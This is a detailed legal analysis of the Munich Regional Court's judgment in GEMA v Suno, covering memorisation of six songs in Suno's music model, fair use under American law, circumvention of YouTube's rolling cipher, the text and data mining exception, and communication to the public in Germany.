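To show that the harm was real, the judges cited YouTube tutorials and forum posts about making cover versions with Suno, and a post by a Suno investor who said she had moved most of her listening to Suno. They also wrote that, with 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, the effect would be considerable even if only one in four prompts, or one in 176, produced a close copy.

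The numbers do not support that conclusion. The rates of one in four and one in 176 come from prompts containing a famous song's full lyrics, and the judges had no figure for how many visitors enter such lyrics. Suno also says it now blocks copyrighted lyrics, which would make close copies rarer if the filters work. GEMA says the filters were not in place when it sued, and a user reported in February 2025 that the service had begun to reject original lyrics.

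The judges' reasoning was stronger where they applied a rule from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), under which courts ask what would happen if the practice became widespread. That rule and the burden of proof may together be enough to support the finding of harm. But the finding rests largely on Suno's failure to disprove harm, not on evidence that anyone stopped paying for "Atemlos".

Finally, Suno cited the public interest in new technology. The judges replied that not all models memorise their training data and that developers can take licences. They quoted Chhabria, who had called it "nonsense" that needing permission would stop the development of language models. Ursula Feindor-Schmidt, a Munich copyright lawyer quoted by PPC Land, concludes that providers of generative models in Europe "will not get around licensing". The part of the judgment on American law does not go that far, because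 it accepts that fair use could still apply where a model does not reproduce the works it was trained on.

### The rolling cipher

The judges also held that Suno broke American law by circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher. Under 17 U.S.C. 1201(a)(1)(A), nobody may circumvent a measure that effectively controls access to a protected work. For measures that only prevent copying, the statute bans trade in circumvention tools but not circumvention itself.

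Suno therefore argued that the cipher controls copying, not access, since anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free. The judges disagreed, citing decisions from Virginia (2021), Connecticut (2022) and California (2026) that treated the cipher as an access control. In their view, one measure can control both access and copying, and it can control access without making access impossible.

GEMA had not sued over the circumvention. The judges treated it as evidence of bad faith under the first fair use factor, although they said that factor already weighed against Suno. They noted that the two California judges disagreed on how far unlawful acquisition matters. But they overstated Alsup's ruling when they said that the pirated origin of the books had kept him from treating training as transformative. Alsup approved the training copies and condemned the pirated library as a separate use. In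 a remark that helps GEMA but did not decide his case, he added that downloading pirated copies would infringe even if the copier immediately used them for a transformative purpose and then discarded them.

The Munich judges' account of Supreme Court case law is also incomplete. They wrote that the Supreme Court clearly counts unlawful acquisition against the user, citing *Harper & Row* (1985), in which a magazine had used a stolen manuscript. They attributed the opposite view to lower courts and scholars. But in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which the judgment cites on other points, the Supreme Court said it was justifiable to doubt whether bad faith has any role in fair use, though it left the question open. An appeal could correct this without changing the result, because the judges had a separate basis for their finding on the first factor.

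The judgment is also inconsistent about whether Suno knew it was breaking Section 1201. In the fair use analysis, the judges did not decide whether Suno had done so deliberately or through an honest mistake about the law, but in ruling on the injunction they wrote that it had done so knowingly.

### An injunction under American law

In Germany, a copyright owner who proves an infringement and a risk of repetition normally gets an injunction. An American court has discretion. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also use in copyright, the claimant must show four things:

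- It has suffered irreparable harm.
- Other remedies, such as money, are not enough.
- The balance of hardship between the parties justifies an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Suno said that a German court lacked the factual basis to apply this standard. The judges answered that German courts also weigh fairness, for example when applying the duty of good faith in Section 242 of the Civil Code (BGB) or, since 2021, when refusing disproportionate patent injunctions.

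The court then found that all four conditions for an injunction were met. Suno was still using the models without a licence, nobody could undo the copying, and GEMA could not calculate its loss because it did not know what other close copies the generator had produced. Damages would cover only past infringement. Suno could avoid the hardship of an injunction by taking the licence GEMA offered, and the public would still have other music generators.

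GEMA's willingness to license weighs against an injunction, since it suggests that money would have been enough. The judges replied that a licence also settles duration, territory and permitted uses. Their answer is fair, and in *eBay* the Supreme Court refused to treat a willingness to license as an automatic bar to an injunction.

The American part of the order forbids Suno from copying the six pieces for training. The continuing harm the judges described, however, comes from models that are still running and producing outputs, and they did not address this mismatch. Suno had already finished training the two versions in the case, so this part of the order does not require it to switch them off or stop serving American users.

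Suno had argued that an injunction was pointless because the training was finished. The judges applied an American rule that a defendant who voluntarily stops the disputed conduct must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again, which Suno had not done. The rule justifies an order about future training, but not the judges' reliance on harm from the existing models.

American law also made it easier to hold Suno liable for damages because, unlike German law, it does not require fault. An infringer's intent matters only for increasing the fixed "statutory" damages that an owner may choose instead of its actual loss, and GEMA had not asked for these. GEMA's claim also met the American three-year time limit, since GEMA added it in October 2025 and Suno itself said that it had collected the recordings between early 2023 and mid-2024.

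### Information that neither law provided

In the United States, GEMA would have obtained the figures it needs for its damages claim through pretrial discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony between the parties. Discovery is procedural, and a German court follows German procedure, which has no equivalent. German law instead gives copyright owners a substantive claim to information under copyright law and general civil law. But American law governed the substance of the training claim, and it gives copyright owners no separate claim to information.

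Either legal system alone would have entitled GEMA to the information, but combining American substantive law with German procedural law would have left it without that right. German lawyers call this a *Normenmangel*, a lack of rules that arises only because a case falls under two legal systems. The judges filled this gap by applying Section 242 BGB by analogy, because German courts derive claims to information from the duty of good faith in that section.

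Suno objected that courts may make such adjustments only where the foreign court would investigate the facts itself. The judges cited earlier German decisions that had adjusted the rules for other procedural differences. They gave GEMA only a claim to the figures it needs. GEMA had not asked for full discovery, which would have opened Suno's internal files.

### American law in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, after the Munich judgment, the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case did not concern generative AI. ROSS, a start-up that has since closed, had built a legal search tool with material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points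 of law in a court decision. Writing for the court, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the use was not fair because ROSS had wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

The ruling supports the Munich court's emphasis on purpose and competition. It also suggests that GEMA might have won even if Suno's output had not closely copied the songs, because ROSS's tool returned court decisions, not headnotes. The Munich judges discussed only two American decisions on AI training, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, although they could already have cited the trial court's February 2025 ruling, which rejected ROSS's defence.

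Commentators disagree about how far *ROSS* reaches. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but that lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court harmed fair use and misapplied the doctrine of merger, which denies protection where an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling does not bind courts in Massachusetts or California, which are in other circuits.

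American courts had still not settled the wider question by 5 November, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In *AI and Copyrights* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association that considers training fair use, sees the combined cases against OpenAI as the most important chance to resolve that question.

The closest comparison is the record companies' litigation against Suno in Massachusetts. They first sued in June 2024, over 560 recordings. Universal and Sony labels filed a second suit over 60,202 more on 18 September 2026 (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). They also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newer v6 models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). In its answer to the second suit, Suno admitted taking training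 audio from YouTube with the downloading program YT-DLP and pleaded fair use (PayAuthors, *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit*, 2026).

The American court has not yet ruled on fair use. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second suit until it rules on fair use in the first. Suno says the first case may also settle whether Section 1201(a) covers the rolling cipher, a point the Munich judges treated as clear. The same day, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV set 22 June 2027 as the deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

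A win for Suno there would not necessarily mean the Munich court was wrong, because the record companies own recordings, whereas GEMA sued over compositions. Under 17 U.S.C. 114(b), a newly made recording does not infringe the copyright in an older one merely by imitating its sound, but it can infringe the copyright in the composition. The labels therefore cannot use soundalike outputs as GEMA did, and have to rely more on the copying itself and on the theory that generated music dilutes their market. Saylor could hold that training on their recordings was fair use without deciding whether the same is true when a model reproduces the melody of "Forever Young".

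## The model stored on servers in Germany: German and EU law on copying

LG München I held that the model on Suno's edge servers in Germany contained the six pieces in a form that counts as a copy. GEMA sought protection for Germany against these copies, so German copyright law applied to them.

### The servers in Germany

Suno uses an outside provider with edge servers around the world, which let users start listening to a song while the model is still generating it. Suno's pleadings mention a "Modal server", apparently referring to the American cloud company Modal. The judges recorded as undisputed that Suno stores the model on such edge servers in Germany for its German users. This could matter on appeal, because under Section 314 ZPO a judgment's statement of facts is evidence of what the parties pleaded.

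Suno disputed how long the generated songs stay in Germany. It said the edge server automatically deletes each song after a few minutes, while another service stores the finished song in the United States. On this account, at most a short-lived copy of an output could exist in Germany. But the argument doesn't apply to the copy of the model, and the reproduction right covers temporary copies anyway.

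GEMA argued that even if Suno had not chosen the region itself, it had knowingly accepted that the provider would store the model in Germany. The judges did not discuss this argument. They wrote that Suno stores the models on edge servers in Germany, and their order also forbids Suno from having third parties make the copies.

The judges were more careful about the outputs, where they asked whether Suno or the user makes the copy. They applied a Federal Court of Justice rule that the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about. Read literally, that rule might make the server provider responsible for the stored model, since the provider's system puts it on a German server. The judges should have said that Suno makes this copy, because Suno supplies the model and orders the service, while the provider only runs the machines.

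Whether Suno knew where the servers were matters mainly for damages, because a German injunction does not require fault. The judges found Suno at least negligent. Anyone who uses protected works must check that they are allowed to, and specialists had known about memorisation since *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) by Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues. The judges did not ask whether Suno knew the servers' location, but a company that pays for servers close to its users has good reason to expect that some will be in Germany.

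### What counts as memorisation

Suno's software cut each recording into slivers, typically 10 to 50 milliseconds long, and turned them into tokens, which are numbers describing properties such as volume and timbre. Training then adjusted the model's parameters over billions of calculations. According to Suno, the result is a set of general patterns, such as which sounds usually go with which words. The model does not contain the original audio files.

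The judges accepted that models learn patterns, but held that this model had also retained the six pieces. They defined memorisation as occurring when the parameters take in at least part of a work's content, not just information such as patterns and correlations. The copy need not be complete or exact. They thought an exact copy was hard to imagine in an audio model, because converting audio into tokens deliberately discards detail, though mostly detail that people would barely hear.

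Suno instead called the output of an exact copy "regurgitation" and the output of something similar a "memorisation effect". It argued that memorisation effects do not prove that the model has stored anything. GEMA replied that researchers do not use the term "memorisation effect".

### From six outputs to the contents of the model

The judges inferred from the outputs that Suno's model contained the music of the six pieces. No expert examined the model's parameters for the court. Suno had trained the model on the pieces, and the model returned their music in response to prompts that contained no music. The matches were too long and detailed to be due to chance, and Suno had not suggested that they were.

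Since Suno returns two recordings per prompt, GEMA had about twice as many recordings to choose from as it entered prompts.

| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings at two per prompt | What the judges found in the output GEMA filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | Same key, tempo and four-part structure; almost the same chorus melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | Every note of the verse melody has a counterpart |
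| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | Same question-and-answer design; some chords and the string parts differ |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | Almost the same melody; the beat is twice as fast |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | Same rhythm; the chorus runs like a second voice below the original |
| "Mambo No. 5" refrain | 4 | 8 | Almost the same melody and the same alternating bass |

Suno accused GEMA of provoking the outputs with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The judges called this "simply false". GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six pieces.

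They also explained why repeating a prompt does not steer the model. One part of Suno's system calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, sometimes at random. The same prompt always produces the same probabilities, so the results vary only because of how the software picks. Entering the prompt again gives the user another chance at the result they want but does not change the probabilities.

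GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs, but it did not file those outputs after Suno disputed this in detail. The court therefore had no evidence of how often the model reproduces any of the songs, but picking the closest of many outputs does not explain the matches. If the model had learned only the general features of Schlager, it would be very unlikely, even in 352 attempts, to produce a song that follows Kristina Bach's melody through four sections in the original key.

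Suno's better argument was that the number and stress of the syllables in the lyrics largely determine the music. The judges agreed that a stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat. But lyrics do not determine the notes, the intervals between them, the chords or the speed, and a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance track. GEMA's decision to sue only over the music helped, because if it had claimed the lyrics, its prompts would have supplied the works it accused Suno of copying.

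A control test could have settled whether lyrics dictate melodies. If they do, the lyrics of a song missing from the training data should also produce something close to that song's tune. Suno knows what it trained on and was best placed to run such a test, but the judges mentioned none. The judges did cite *Bob's Confetti* (2025), in which Roh, Novack, Peng and colleagues gave music models nonsense text that imitated the sound and rhyme of real lyrics. Suno's model was especially prone to produce music very close to the original song. This supports Suno's claim that the sound of the words matters, but many melodies fit the same syllables, so it does not explain why the model produced the original one.

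Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1 per cent of the training data. The judges called this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything. The arithmetic supports them, since Suno trained on millions of recordings and 1 per cent of just one million is 10,000. If the model had room for only a hundredth of that, it could still hold 100 recordings. A composition also takes up much less space than a recording, because a melody and its chords contain far less information than the sound of a performance.

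Suno then asked why the model would have memorised these six songs in particular. The judges said GEMA did not have to explain this, although they had already mentioned the likely reason. Researchers suspect that models memorise mainly what appears many times in the training data, and Suno said that its data could include several versions of a work. All six songs are hits that people often cover and upload. GEMA may also have picked the songs that best supported its claim, so the case does not show what share of the training data the model memorised.

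Suno said that a model trained on several versions of a song learns strong links between the song's title or lyrics and its musical features, so a prompt containing lyrics that are rare in the training data leads to similar music. Suno offered this explanation of the outputs as an alternative to storage, but it comes close to conceding storage, because a link strong enough to produce the melody of "Forever Young" from its lyrics is what the judges meant by memorisation.

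The inference is therefore sound for most of the songs. It is weakest for "Rasputin", because part of the verse resembles a Turkish folk song that the model could have learned from other recordings, and the chorus has a different melody. "Daddy Cool" also differs from the original in several places. But the judges relied on the combination of features in each song, and the lyrics do not explain that combination either.

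The court's most questionable step was refusing Suno's request for a court-appointed expert on whether the model stores the songs. The judges said that whether parameters amount to a copy is a legal question, and that Suno had neither properly engaged with GEMA's studies nor plausibly explained the outputs another way. The first reason is right but incomplete, because what the parameters contain is a question of fact. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' commentary *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) predicts that expert evidence will be critical in similar cases in future.

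### Why a memorised song is a copy in law

Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether temporary or permanent, whole or partial. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act implements it. German courts treat any physical fixation as a copy if it can make a work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A CD counts, for example, even though people need a player to hear it.

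The judges found the physical fixation in the parameters, which are data on a server. Suno objected that the parameters are only probabilities, with no identifiable song among them. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but keeps what people can hear, and which the EU Court of Justice treats as a copy. They also compared it to a progressively stored JPEG, which is a copy of a picture even though the information is scattered throughout the file. By this reasoning, a model can contain a song even if it has lost detail and no single parameter represents the melody.

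The comparisons answer the objections about lost detail and scattered data, but not Suno's main point. An MP3 player produces the same recording from the same file every time, whereas Suno's model needs the lyrics and may need many attempts. The judges focused on what the model can do, and considered it enough that training enables it to generate likely sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the song.

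Suno also argued that nobody owns a "parameter player" that could make the songs audible. The judges replied that the music generator itself does this, with an ordinary computer and a simple prompt. Simmons & Simmons call this a test of "indirect perceptibility". The judges added that the law does not require that an ordinary user be able to retrieve a song, so one that only someone with full access to the parameters could retrieve would also be a copy. They acknowledged that a leading German commentary disagrees.

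Suno relied on EU case law for a stricter test, under which a copy must have a precise and objective form that does not depend on context. The judges traced this test to *Levola Hengelo* (2018), in which the EU Court of Justice held that the taste of a spreadable cheese cannot be a copyright work. They said that case concerned what can be a work, not what counts as a copy of one. Their reading is fair, because "Big in Japan" clearly has a precise form and the law does not require every copy of it to have one.

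Suno also argued that a copy needs a stable, addressable storage state from which anyone can retrieve the work repeatedly. The judges found nothing in Article 2 about repeatable playback. Section 16(2) of the German act does mention it, but the legislature added those words in 1965 to make clear that records and tapes were covered, not to narrow the right. The judges also said that full access to the parameters would make the songs retrievable regardless of context. They cited no evidence that anyone could retrieve the songs from Suno's model this way, though an expert could have tested the claim.

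Under this approach, how likely a model is to output a song matters only as evidence that the model contains it. A model that reproduced a song once in 10,000 attempts would still contain a copy, if nothing else could explain the match. This is consistent with GEMA losing on the making-available right, because the reproduction right does not require public access. Developers also have no clear threshold to meet, because a low rate of copying does not prove that a model contains no copies.

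### Why the text and data mining exception failed

As a fallback, Suno relied on Germany's exception for text and data mining. The exception is in Section 44b of the Copyright Act and is based on Article 4 of the EU's DSM Directive. The exception permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis to find information such as patterns, trends and correlations, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

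The judges accepted that the exception can apply to AI training, partly because the German legislature had mentioned machine learning when it introduced Section 44b. They separated the process into phases. When a developer downloads works and converts them into a usable format, it makes copies to analyse them, and the exception can cover those copies. The analysis itself does not infringe copyright, because it extracts only unprotected information. But if training leaves a song in the parameters, that copy serves no further analysis, so the exception does not cover it.

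For example, a researcher may copy 10,000 novels onto her computer to study how writers use commas. If the program she builds from the results can also print whole chapters of the novels, she has kept more than information about commas.

Suno argued that the exception in Article 4 covers copies made at any stage, including those that simply accompany the analysis. The judges relied on the article's wording, which covers only copies made for the purpose of text and data mining. They also refused to extend the exception by analogy. They reasoned that the legislature had left authors without payment because it expected preparatory copies to do them little harm, whereas a model that reproduces songs competes with the originals. They also considered it unfair to make authors bear the risk of memorisation, because the developer creates that risk.

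This reasoning is convincing for the stored songs, but the judges also wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. That wider conclusion does not follow from separating the phases. A preparatory copy still serves analysis even if a later step leaves some works in the model, and a court can prohibit the memorised copy without prohibiting the preparatory one.

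The judges also went too far when they answered Suno's claim that EU and German law had approved its business model. They said neither EU nor German law allows a company to take other people's property for free and profit from it. But Article 4 does allow this within limits, since commercial companies can rely on it without paying authors.

The judges gave Suno's lack of lawful access to the songs as a separate reason why it could not use the exception. Works that anyone can open on the internet are normally lawfully accessible, but Suno had bypassed the rolling cipher to download songs that YouTube only lets people play. The judges treated the cipher as an effective technical protection measure under Section 95a of the act even though Suno had defeated it, noting that a law against circumvention would be unnecessary if only perfect protection counted.

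This reason would support the result even if a higher court disagreed about memorised copies and the exception. But it depends on how Suno obtained the songs, so it would not apply to a developer that had trained on files it was allowed to download.

The judges did not have to decide whether anyone had validly opted out. GEMA pointed to a notice on its own website and to YouTube's terms of use, cipher and robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated programs. Suno replied that GEMA's notice was not machine-readable and was in the wrong place, that the relevant instruction was missing from YouTube's robots.txt file until June 2025, and that YouTube, as only a licensee, could not opt out for the composers. Simmons & Simmons list the notices on YouTube among the undisputed facts, but Suno denied that those notices existed.

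### Why the court did not ask the EU Court of Justice

Reproduction is a concept of EU law, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. Suno asked the Munich court to pause the case and refer questions to that court. According to SKW Schwarz, the judges refused because EU case law had already sufficiently clarified the questions about reproduction and communication to the public.

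The refusal was lawful because, under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a court whose judgment is open to appeal may refer a question but does not have to. Only a court of last instance must refer, and there are exceptions, such as when the answer is obvious.

The reason is less persuasive, because the judges themselves wrote that neither EU nor German law has a firm definition of reproduction and that German scholars disagree about whether a model contains copies. The EU decisions they cited concerned MP3 files, satellite decoders and digitised books, not trained models. The judges could reasonably decide the case by analogy, but their need for an analogy suggests that the question was still open.

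A reference to the EU Court would have delayed a case that had already lasted 18 months, and the EU Court was already considering a related case, *Like Company v Google*. Simmons & Simmons noted on 19 August 2026 that this case might clarify both reproduction and the text and data mining exception. They expected the opinion of the Advocate General, who advises the court, on 3 September. The Munich court could also have waited for the EU Court's ruling in that case, but this would have left GEMA without an order in the meantime.

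### If the model ran outside Germany

The table shows what would have remained of GEMA's claims under German law if Suno had served German users from the start with a model stored only abroad.

| Act | Would the German claim survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the songs in the model | No | There would be no copy of the model in Germany |
| Offering the service to German users | Probably | People in Germany could still use it, but the court's reasoning relies partly on the German servers |
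| Communicating the six outputs to the public | Probably | Users in Germany would still receive them |
| Copying the six outputs | In part | No copies on German edge servers, but still copies in the memory of users' devices |

If the model were on a server in the Netherlands, GEMA could seek protection under Dutch copyright law. This would change little in substance, because the Netherlands must also implement Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive and Article 4 of the DSM Directive. A Dutch court would not have to follow the Munich court's interpretation. But under the Munich court's broad reading of Section 131(2) VGG, GEMA could bring the Dutch claim in Munich together with its German ones.

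Moving the model to the United States would matter more, because whether the stored model is a copy would then depend on American law. The judges left that question open.

It is less clear whether the claim about the service depends on the servers. The judges wrote that Suno infringes the right of communication to the public in Germany because the model is also stored on servers there, which suggests that the claim would fail without them. But the judges also relied on the fact that anyone with an internet connection can register and reach the songs, which is true wherever the model runs. A higher court could uphold the claim on the basis of the users in Germany instead of the servers.

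For the copies on users' devices, Suno invoked Section 44a of the act, which permits some temporary copies that have no economic significance of their own. The judges answered that the copies do have economic significance, because letting users listen during generation helps Suno keep customers. That argument relies heavily on the speed of the edge servers, but the judges' other argument would apply without them. The exception requires the copy to serve either a lawful use or a transmission between third parties, and the outputs were unlawful.

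Suno told the court too late that it had removed the model's weights from Germany. If it has, it may already be complying with the ban on storing the songs there. It would still owe damages for the earlier storage and have to stop offering the songs to German users.

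## The service offered to users in Germany: German and EU law on public communication

Even if Suno ran its model only on foreign servers, people in Germany could use the generator to produce something very close to "Forever Young". LG München I found that offering the generator to the public in Germany and producing the six outputs that GEMA filed both infringed copyright there.

Both findings rest on Article 3(1) of the InfoSoc Directive, which lets authors control the communication of their works to the public. The article expressly includes making a work available so that people can access it where and when they choose, as on a streaming service. Section 19a of the German Copyright Act contains this making-available right. Section 15(2) lists it with other communication rights, but the list is open, so German courts can recognise an unnamed one where Article 3(1) goes further than those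 listed.

### Why the making-available right failed

GEMA argued that Suno's users could access the generator, and therefore the songs inside it, whenever and wherever they wanted. Suno replied that it never offered any particular song, and that a user could only try to get one by prompting, with a result that depended on chance.

The judges agreed with Suno. GEMA had to prove that users could reach the songs with each prompt, but users might need as many as 176 prompts.

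GEMA entered the prompt for "Atemlos" 176 times, which does not show how many times a user would need to enter it. An earlier attempt might already have been close enough, but GEMA had filed further outputs only for songs outside the case. The judges also applied the highest number to all six pieces, although GEMA had entered only four prompts for the "Mambo No. 5" refrain.

GEMA therefore lost this point for lack of evidence. A claimant who filed every output and showed that most were close copies could still win under Section 19a. The loss had little effect on GEMA because the court prohibited the same conduct on the basis of its fallback argument.

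### Why the broader right succeeded

The unnamed right under Section 15(2) requires an act of communication and a public. The judges read "act of communication" broadly, as EU case law requires, and held that giving people the possibility of access is enough, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, Suno communicated the songs as soon as it opened the generator to users, before anyone typed in the lyrics.

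This is in tension with the ruling on Section 19a. The judges wrote that Suno held the songs ready for retrieval just after finding that users could not retrieve them when they chose. They also took the rule about possible access partly from the provision on making works available online in Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty. GEMA had failed to prove that form of communication.

The EU Court of Justice has, however, applied the same rule where users cannot choose the time. In *SGAE* (2006), which the Munich judges cited, a hotel communicated television programmes to its guests by supplying a signal to the sets in their rooms, whether or not the guests switched them on. The guests could not choose when a programme started. Suno's case still differs because a hotel guest who switches on the set is certain to receive the programme, while a Suno user may not get the song. No EU decision cited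 in the judgment deals with access that depends on chance, so an appeal court could reasonably see this as an open question.

Under EU case law, a public is an indefinite and fairly large number of potential recipients. Suno objected that each output went only to the user who had requested it, unless that user published it, and that nobody else could reliably generate it again. The judges answered that anyone with an internet connection could register for free and access the same songs. They considered it enough that many people could do so one after another.

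That answer is convincing because the protected work is the composition, not a particular recording of it. If 50 users receive 50 different recordings that all follow the melody of "Big in Japan", they have all received the same work. The answer is more convincing for the offer than for the six outputs, each of which Suno delivered to one member of GEMA's team. The judges treated those outputs as public by counting everyone else who might have obtained something similar, so their finding on the outputs adds little to their finding on the offer.

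They supported it with the same monthly visitor figure they used for fair use. That figure is worldwide, but the right at issue exists only in Germany, and the judgment contains no figure for German users. The missing figure probably doesn't matter, because the test concerns potential recipients and the service was open to everyone in the country.

The public must also be new, meaning one the rightsholder did not have in mind when authorising an earlier communication. The six songs were already on YouTube, but the judges relied on case law under which copying a work from one website to another without permission reaches a new public. They held that this applied all the more to a model.

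PPC Land gives a different account of both points, reporting that the court relied on Suno's more than one million paying subscribers and on training being a distinct technical process. In the judgment, these are GEMA's arguments, and the judges adopted neither as a reason.

### Who is responsible for the outputs

Suno argued that GEMA alone was responsible for the outputs, because GEMA had typed in complete lyrics with the aim of producing infringements, which Suno's terms of use prohibited. Suno also argued that a company that only supplies software does not commit its users' infringements.

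The judges held that Suno had communicated the songs directly, because it had chosen the training data and had designed and trained the model, which memorised the songs as a result. GEMA's prompts contained no melody, harmony or rhythm, so the music could only have come from Suno.

EU law sets extra conditions for those who only help others communicate works, such as operators of video platforms. Courts mainly consider whether the operator plays a central role and acts deliberately. Suno argued that these conditions applied to every communication. The judges disagreed, but added that Suno met them anyway. Suno knew about memorisation from published research, and the use of its service for cover versions was well known. It also made money from the service and had deliberately bypassed YouTube's protection to get the recordings.

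The fallback is weaker than the main reasoning. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU Court held that a platform operator does not act deliberately merely because it knows in general terms that users share infringing content. Most of the evidence against Suno shows general knowledge of this kind. Bypassing the rolling cipher shows how Suno obtained the songs, but not that it expected the generator to reproduce them. If a higher court treated Suno as an intermediary, GEMA would probably need better evidence of what the company knew. The result therefore depends mostly on the finding that Suno supplied the music itself.

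The judges applied a different test to the copies created when the generator produces an output. German courts use concepts from criminal law to decide who is responsible for a copy, and ask who controlled the act. Suno pointed to online radio recorders, services that record broadcasts at a user's request. The Federal Court of Justice can treat the user as the maker of such a recording, because the service only provides the equipment. The judges replied that Suno's model is not a recording device. A radio recorder saves a broadcast that the user selected, whereas Suno's model supplied a melody that nobody had entered.

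The judges accepted that a provider might lose control of the act if a user provokes the output. They contrasted GEMA's unchanged prompts with a series of altered prompts that steer the model towards a result. Suno also lets users upload sample recordings. If a user uploaded "Forever Young" and asked for a version with faster drums, the melody would come from the user, and the model could return it without having memorised the song. The reasoning against Suno would not cover that case, although a court might find the company liable on other grounds.

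Simmons & Simmons expect rightsholders to need evidence of repeatable outputs that is not "over-engineered and suggestive". Rightsholders can apply the standard in the judgment, which is that the prompt should leave out whatever they claim the model copied.

GEMA also claimed that the outputs distorted the songs, which would violate the composers' moral rights under Section 14 of the act. The judges did not decide this claim because their other findings already justified an injunction.

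### Why the hosting defence failed

Suno also relied on Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on online intermediaries. The article protects a hosting service from liability for information its users provide, as long as the service does not know the information is illegal or removes it promptly after finding out. A forum operator, for example, is not automatically liable when a member posts a photograph without the copyright holder's permission.

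The judges left open whether Article 6 can prevent an injunction at all. They held that the article did not cover the outputs in any case, because the outputs were Suno's own information. EU case law protects a host whose role is neutral and passive, but not one whose active role gives it knowledge of or control over the content. Suno had generated the recordings, and GEMA's prompts had not determined the music.

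Suno also relied on Article 6(3), which removes the protection from online marketplaces that make consumers believe they are buying from the marketplace itself. Suno inferred that hosts are liable for content they present as their own only in that situation. The judges disagreed, saying that EU law determines what counts as information provided by users and that the EU Court had not used that criterion.

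The same court had reached a similar result two months earlier in a case that did not involve copyright. According to PPC Land, it held Google liable in May 2026 for defamatory statements in AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches, and refused to treat Google as a host.

The defence might be stronger for Suno's music service, which is separate from the generator and lets users publish their songs and listen to songs that others have released. Suno said that only this service could communicate outputs to a public, and that it acted there as a platform. GEMA had not sued over the service. Suno's model generates the songs on it, but users decide to publish them, so GEMA could argue that Suno provided the songs and Suno could argue that the users did.

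### What places the service in Germany

The country-of-protection rule made German law applicable, but it did not establish that Suno did anything in Germany. A composer could ask a court to apply German copyright law to a concert in Lima, but would lose, because German copyright covers only acts in Germany. An online service operates in several places, so a court needs a rule for deciding where the service's acts take place.

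LG München I relied on both the German servers and worldwide access, and did not set out such a rule. The court did not examine whether Suno had directed its service at Germany, and the judgment does not record Suno arguing that it had not.

Neither the server's location nor access makes a good general rule. If the server's location were decisive, a provider could escape German law by renting a server in Zurich. If access were enough, a radio station in Brazil that put its programmes online would have to comply with the copyright law of every country. Access may still be enough to give a court jurisdiction, which is a separate matter.

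The EU Court has developed a middle course known as targeting, under which courts consider whether a business aims its activity at the public of a particular country. In *Donner* (C-5/11, 2012), an Italian company advertised in German and sold replicas of Bauhaus furniture to customers in Germany, where copyright protected the designs. The buyers formally acquired the furniture in Italy, and Titus Donner's haulage firm delivered it and collected the money. The EU Court held that a trader distributes works in the country of delivery if it directs advertising at people there and provides them with a specific means of delivery and payment, or lets someone else do so.

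*Football Dataco v Sportradar* (C-173/11, 2012) applied the idea to the internet. Football Dataco, which compiled live data from English and Scottish matches, accused the German company Sportradar of copying the data and sending it to users in Britain from servers in Germany and Austria. The EU Court held that sending the data takes place at least in the country whose public the sender intends to target, though a website being accessible in a country is not enough. The court refused to look only at the server's location, because a company could then avoid a country's law by putting its server elsewhere.

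The court mentioned as signs of targeting that the data concerned British matches and that Sportradar had sold access to betting companies serving British customers. The use of English could also be a sign, since it was not the language of the countries from which Sportradar operated.

*Donner* concerned the distribution of physical copies and *Sportradar* the special EU right in databases, not the right of communication to the public. Their reasoning still fits online music well, and the table applies it to what the Munich judgment records about Suno.

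| Fact about Suno | Does it suggest that Suno targeted Germany? |
|---|---|
| Anyone with an internet connection can register | No. Access alone is not enough under *Sportradar* |
| The website is hosted in the United States | No, but *Sportradar* prevents Suno from relying on this to escape German law |
| Suno offers a mobile app | Hardly, unless it released or advertised the app specifically for Germany |
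| Subscriptions cost 10 or 30 US dollars | No. Dollar prices suggest a uniform worldwide offer |
| The generator sings German lyrics and accepts "Schlager" as a style | Somewhat. This makes the service useful to Germans, but GEMA supplied the words |
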